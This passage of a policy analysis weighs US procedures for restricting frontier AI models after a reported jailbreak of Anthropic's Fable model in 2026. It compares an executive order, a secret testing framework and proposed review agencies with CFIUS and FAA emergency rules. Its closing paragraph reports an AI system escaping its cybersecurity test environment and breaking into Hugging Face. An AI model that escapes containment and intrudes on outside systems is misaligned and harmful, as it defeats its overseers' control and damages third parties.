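Officials can also be more generous with such requests than CoCom was. Nobody could get Toshiba Machine's equipment back once it was in Leningrad, but a provider could quickly cut off a power company that misused its model. That makes it reasonable to grant a low-risk request when nobody objects by the deadline, instead of leaving the user blocked as CoCom did.

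The evidence may also be easier to share. CoCom's members often argued about what the Soviet military would do with a computer years later, and smaller countries had to ask their own industries for technical advice. With an AI service, experts can test a jailbreak by trying it. According to a Politico story cited in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past*, American officials told Amodei in June that the National Security Agency had verified the jailbreak in Amazon's report. If so, the agency could have sent the prompts and results to its British counterpart the same day.

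## Proposals for a standing review process

In June 2026, no law required American officials to test a reported jailbreak before acting on it, or to choose a remedy that fitted the results. President Trump had ordered a voluntary testing program ten days before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Some critics of the June order want Congress to create a firmer process. Others oppose any requirement to get permission before releasing a model.

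### The executive order of June 2

Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary program for examining models before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models." A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help officials choose those partners.

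Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This means only that agencies can't use the testing program as their authority for a license requirement, though the White House and the R Street Institute have both treated it as a ban on licensing. Elsewhere in the order, Trump preserved the powers that agencies already had by law, which include the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) power to send "is informed" letters. The June 12 letter therefore conflicted more clearly with the spirit of the order than with its text. Anthropic couldn't have enforced the order in any case, because Trump included the standard clause that it creates no legal rights.

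### A framework that few companies have read

On August 3 a White House official said the AI framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went over it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others the next day but did not plan to publish it. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had already reviewed a draft in July, according to *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*.

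Public information about the framework comes mostly from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk, but that officials have not clearly defined either term. Developers should submit models that are nearly ready to launch. Officials from several agencies then test the models in high-security environments, log all access, and restrict their use by the developer's own employees.

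The framework apparently excludes models with downloadable weights. That spares their developers some work, but it is odd as a safety policy, because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

Partner governments know little more than the public. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner.

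Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the controls on Anthropic were a step toward objective, government-wide standards (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). The framework may contain such standards, but a company that wasn't in the August meetings can't plan around them. By early September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups was also asking the White House to publish it (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

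### Rasser's review agency

Rasser wants Congress to create an independent AI security review agency and, separately, a new legal power for emergencies. The agency would grow out of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center. He argues that officials would end up using export law again if the agency had no powers of its own, and that without a credible evaluator, the new power would lead to restrictions that nobody had checked.

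Every frontier model would go through a 30-day review before release, with outside validation and written findings. If a credible and acute threat appeared later, the agency would have 72 hours for an emergency review, after which it could impose a temporary order. It would then have 30 days to obtain independent validation and write a full determination. The government would bear the burden of proof, courts could review the result, and an order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline.

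The remedy would depend on what the agency found:

- For a narrow jailbreak, the developer would patch the model and monitor it.
- For moderate help with misuse, it would narrow access and keep more detailed logs.
- For a high-risk capability behind safeguards that users can bypass, it would face temporary restrictions and have to fix the problem.
- For an acute national security threat, the agency would issue an emergency order, review the matter in secret and bring in other departments.

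Rasser proposes that allied governments first recognize each other's security evaluations, then agree on common tests, and only much later align their export controls. He would build on an existing network of ten governments and add India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan.

Rasser works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and was previously an executive at two AI startups. He writes in a personal capacity. His main concern is American competitiveness, and he fears that unpredictable shutdowns will push foreign customers toward Chinese models. This concern gives him reason to favor clear procedures, but also to assume that a review won't slow companies much.

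### Amodei's blocking power

Days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay proposing that the government be able to "block or deter deployment" of a dangerous model. As Rozenshtein quotes it, Amodei would require a finding, "in light of third-party assessment," that the model presented unacceptable risks. He also wanted "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions."

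The outside assessment is the main improvement on what happened in June. "Unacceptable risk" was already the test in the regulation Lutnick cited, so using the same words in a new law wouldn't make restrictions much easier to predict.

Amodei's proposal would bind Anthropic, which is some evidence of sincerity. But a large company can afford assessments that a small rival can't. Anthropic also had an interest in protection from hostile officials, because it had been fighting the Pentagon for months. After the order ended, Anthropic asked for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers. It also offered government testers its own staff and a "significant compute allocation."

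### Liccardo's letter and the bills in Congress

Some of the questions that Rep. Sam Liccardo and three colleagues sent Lutnick on June 18 imply a procedure, although they did not propose one. Their letter, published by Liccardo's office, asked who had prepared the technical evaluations and whether the Department would make any general control through notice and comment. They requested answers by June 26 and offered to hear secret material in a classified meeting. Liccardo represents part of Silicon Valley, where many AI companies and their employees are based, although the letter's two Republican signers come from elsewhere.

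Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin sponsored the FRONTIER Act with Democrat Lori Trahan and others. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, describes duties that depend on the developer's size. Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or limit a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to a PolicyRisk summary, a provisional order could last up to about 45 days and a final order generally up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew the final order.

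"Imminent catastrophic risk" is a stricter test than "unacceptable risk," and officials might have struggled to meet it with Amazon's report. But under the bill, the official who signed the June letter would still make the decision, and a provisional order could last more than twice as long as the June order did.

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers above a compute threshold submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. IAPP's *A view from DC* explains that the draft Great American AI Act, which the FRONTIER Act was developed as part of, would instead rely on private audits and give no agency a veto over releases. Another bill, on BIS's licensing work, responds partly to uncertainty about "is informed" letters. It passed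 the House Foreign Affairs Committee in June, according to Global Sanctions' *Licence Enhancement Act passes House Foreign Affairs Committee* (2026). All of these bills have the same January deadline as the Remote Access Security Act.

### The case against preclearance

The R Street Institute, which favors free markets and limited government, opposes requiring developers to get clearance before a release. Trump had planned a 90-day review window, but cut it to 30 days and made it voluntary after industry leaders argued that the longer window would slow American companies relative to Chinese ones.

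R Street also argues that every model, like all software, has flaws that need patching, so a government that treats each flaw as a crisis could stop almost any release. It adds that once officials have used a power against one company, later administrations can use it against any company they find inconvenient.

These are good reasons to limit a review agency, but weaker reasons to have no procedure, because the government used its power in June without one. The Center for American Progress, on the left, calls the present system de facto licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. R Street's Adam Thierer, quoted by Nolan, similarly calls it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime."

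The table compares the existing framework with the three proposals that would let the government restrict a model. A dash marks a point that is unspecified or unclear.

| | Executive order | Rasser | Amodei | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Developer volunteers a model that may pass a classified threshold | Any frontier release, or a credible and acute threat | Outside assessment finds unacceptable risk | Imminent catastrophic risk |
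| Decider | NSA director decides which models are covered; developer decides on release | Independent agency | The government | Commerce Secretary |
| Time limits | Up to 30 days of access | 30 days before release; in an emergency, 72 hours and then 30 days | — | About 45 days, then up to 90, renewable |
| Company's access to evidence | Officials share assessments "as appropriate" | Written findings, including an unclassified version | — | — |
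| Review | No enforceable rights | Courts | Protections against favoritism | — |
| Role for partners | Unclear whether governments can be trusted partners | Mutual recognition of evaluations | — | — |

### The clock for foreign investments

American law already contains deadlines for security decisions. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4565, CFIUS, the committee that blocked Ralls's wind farms, works to a fixed schedule:

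1. Once it accepts a notice of a deal, it has 45 days to review it.
2. If it still has concerns, it has another 45 days to investigate, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances.
3. If it refers the deal to the President, the President has 15 days to announce a decision.

The schedule lasts at most 120 days, although companies sometimes withdraw a notice and refile, which restarts it. The committee can suspend a pending deal during the review. It can also accept conditions instead of a ban, so it has some of the intermediate remedies that Rasser wants.

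A 120-day process would be far too slow for AI models. CFIUS is a better precedent for what a company gets in return for filing. Filing is voluntary for most deals, but companies have a good reason to file anyway, because once the committee has cleared a deal, the government can generally reopen it only if the companies gave false or incomplete information or seriously broke the agreed conditions.

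Trump's testing program offers no comparable protection, as Anthropic found three days after launching Fable. Congress could turn the program into a safe harbor by adding such protection, but officials would still need to be able to reopen a case if someone found a serious jailbreak.

### Emergency orders in aviation

Aviation law is a better model for the first week of an emergency. Under 49 U.S.C. § 44709, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend an airline's operating certificate. It must normally hear from the airline first, and an appeal puts the suspension on hold. If the FAA declares an emergency, it can ground the airline immediately, but it must still give its reasons.

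The airline then has 48 hours to challenge the claim that there is an emergency. The challenge goes to the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency best known for investigating crashes, which has five days to rule. If the Board finds no emergency that requires immediate action, the airline can fly again while the appeal continues. The Board must decide the whole appeal within 60 days, and the airline can then go to court.

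If Anthropic had held the same rights when it received Lutnick's letter on Friday, June 12, it could have filed a challenge by Sunday evening. A reviewer outside the Commerce Department would have had to rule on the emergency by Friday, June 19, eleven days before Lutnick withdrew the order. The Department could still have acted immediately, and the reviewer would have had only a narrow question to answer in those five days.

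Aviation law doesn't provide the five-day check in every emergency. When the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes, it used a different emergency power, which doesn't include the check. The aircraft stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. Taking a model offline for every customer resembles grounding a type of aircraft at least as much as it resembles suspending one airline, so Congress would have to write the quick challenge into any AI law.

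### The June facts under Rasser's plan

Suppose that Congress had adopted Rasser's plan in 2025 and the agency had enough staff by the following spring.

Anthropic would submit both models by May 10, 30 days before their planned release on June 9. The agency might well miss the jailbreak that Amazon later found, as the actual testers did. But it would have detailed results for Fable, Mythos and weaker models, and Anthropic could show customers written findings.

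On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury Secretary about the jailbreak. The Secretary passes the report to the agency, which has until Sunday evening to check it.

On Friday, June 12, testers run Amazon's prompts on Fable and on weaker models. It isn't clear from Rasser's article whether the agency could restrict Fable during the tests. He describes the temporary order as following the 72-hour review, but he would also allow an emergency order for an acute threat. Spies could have used the jailbreak all weekend if the agency had to wait. With an emergency order, Fable might have gone offline on Friday night, as it did, but the agency would have had little reason to take Mythos from vetted partners.

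On Sunday, June 14, the agency would announce its judgment and choose a remedy. Anthropic later found that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report. If the agency's testers had found the same, the agency would probably have ordered a patch and monitoring, and Fable would have been back online that night or never have gone offline. The NSA had reportedly verified the jailbreak, which shows that the technique worked but not how much it added to what attackers could already do. If testers had suspected that a persistent attacker could get much further, the agency could have limited Fable to customers whose identities Anthropic had checked.

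Under Rasser's deadlines, the full determination would have been due by July 14, 30 days after the temporary order. Lutnick withdrew the real order on June 30, so a restriction could have lasted two weeks longer under the proposal. Anthropic would have gained a narrower order and written reasons that a judge could review, but no guarantee that the order would end sooner.

Poland would have gained less. Mutual recognition might have let British testers help over the weekend, but Rasser's plan includes no step for contacting the Polish government.

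Rasser also doesn't propose removing hosted models from BIS's authority. The new procedure would protect companies only if officials had to use it. If Congress left the power to send "is informed" letters untouched, an official who didn't want to wait until Sunday, or disliked the agency's answer, could send one instead.

### Capture by industry

A review agency could come to serve the companies it reviews. Rasser replies that the June order already had this problem, since a company's private report led to a shutdown without an independent check. He calls Amazon a competitor of Anthropic but does not mention that it was also a major investor.

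His plan includes sensible protections. Congress would fund the agency directly instead of through industry fees, staff would face a cooling-off period before joining a company, and Congress would have to renew the agency periodically. He also wants several accredited evaluators to compete. If developers chose their own evaluators, strict ones could lose customers, so the agency should assign them. The agency should also be wary of relying on offers of staff and computing power like Anthropic's.

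Nolan reports a different worry among smaller developers, that customers will prefer closed models the government has approved. Rasser counts this preference as a benefit, because a rigorous American review could help sell American models abroad. He compares the review to FedRAMP, a program that lets federal agencies reuse one another's security approvals of cloud services. Both predictions could come true. An approval that helps Anthropic win a contract in Warsaw would hurt a startup that can't get a review, so the agency would have to accept small developers' models for review on the same timetable as large developers'.

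### Political control

The Commerce Secretary can dismiss CAISI's leaders at will. Administration officials told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out Trump's order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Rasser accepts that CAISI is politically exposed and argues that Congress should therefore give its successor fixed terms and protected funding.

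Fixed terms may not be enough to keep reviewers independent. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of two independent boards while they challenged their dismissals, although Congress had tried to protect them. Deadlines don't keep politics out either. Takiguchi (2026) lists the U.S. Steel case, which came up during an election campaign, among several questionable presidential decisions under CFIUS's rules.

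Other parts of Rasser's plan depend less on who runs the agency. An order with a fixed end date expires even if a loyalist is in charge, and a court can check written findings against the evidence. A president determined to punish a company could still appoint someone willing to write unsound findings by the deadline, but officials would then have to defend those findings before a judge.

The choice of agency also affects how much of the review outsiders can see. Trump gave the central role to the NSA, whose test is classified. Trahan, quoted by Nolan, argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned." A civilian agency would still need the NSA's help to judge hacking abilities, but it could publish more of its reasoning.

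### Too few testers

According to Rasser, CAISI has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024, around a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. Reviewing every frontier model would require far more staff and money. He cites an estimate of $84 million a year for a properly equipped center, and the draft Great American AI Act would provide $100 million. Hiring would probably be harder than funding, since the government would be competing with AI companies for the same people. Rasser proposes allowing higher pay and borrowing staff from the NSA and national laboratories.

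Congress could also create duties without providing the staff to carry them out. The title of a LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, makes that complaint about the House bill.

Rasser argues that an agency could review a frontier model in 72 hours, though developers test their own for months, because an emergency review would check one specific claim against results the agency already had. That is convincing for a case like Amazon's, in which testers could run a known set of prompts, but less so for a vague warning that a foreign group has been misusing a model, because testers might not know what to look for. Hoefer also doubts that agencies have the technical capacity to judge how much a model adds to what is available worldwide, and every rung of Rasser's ladder depends on that kind of judgment.

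### Delay

Rasser argues that a scheduled review costs less than the risk of a sudden shutdown, and that most of the 30 days would overlap with testing that companies already do. A rough calculation shows how much depends on the overlap. Let *d* be the number of days a review adds to each release, *p* the share of releases for which it would prevent an 18-day shutdown, and *k* the number of times worse a day of shutdown is than a day of delay. Counting only these costs, the review is worthwhile if

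*d* < 18 × *p* × *k*.

Suppose a review would prevent a shutdown for one release in 20, and that a day of shutdown does ten times as much harm as a day of delay because customers already depend on the model. The review would then be worthwhile if it delayed each release by fewer than nine days. It would do more harm than good if companies had to wait another 30 days after finishing their own testing.

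This leaves out the attacks a review might prevent, which could justify a much longer wait. It also leaves out a drawback of keeping developers' own staff away from a model during the review, as the secret framework reportedly does, which is that engineers can't easily fix what the testers find without using the model.

### A permanent regime from one bad case

Congress would be creating a lasting institution in response to an 18-day episode, and agencies rarely give up powers. Rasser's answer is a sunset clause, but Congress often renews programs without much thought. In May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared a possible security review to the Food and Drug Administration's drug approval process, which can take years.

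The June order also supports only one half of his plan, the quick procedure for emergencies. That procedure would have helped, but a mandatory review before release would probably have missed Amazon's jailbreak, as the earlier testing did. Congress could create the emergency procedure first, keep reviews before release voluntary, and give developers who pass them some protection, as CFIUS does. It could make reviews mandatory later if dangerous models kept reaching the public untested.

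Another warning came in July, when OpenAI disclosed that an AI system undergoing a cybersecurity test had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Coleman recounts. The model was unreleased, so neither an export control on customers nor a review just before launch would have prevented the break-in. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a developer's internal use of a model as well. That power addresses a gap, but officials could also use it to halt work that no customer or partner government knows about, so outsiders would be less likely to notice a mistaken order.
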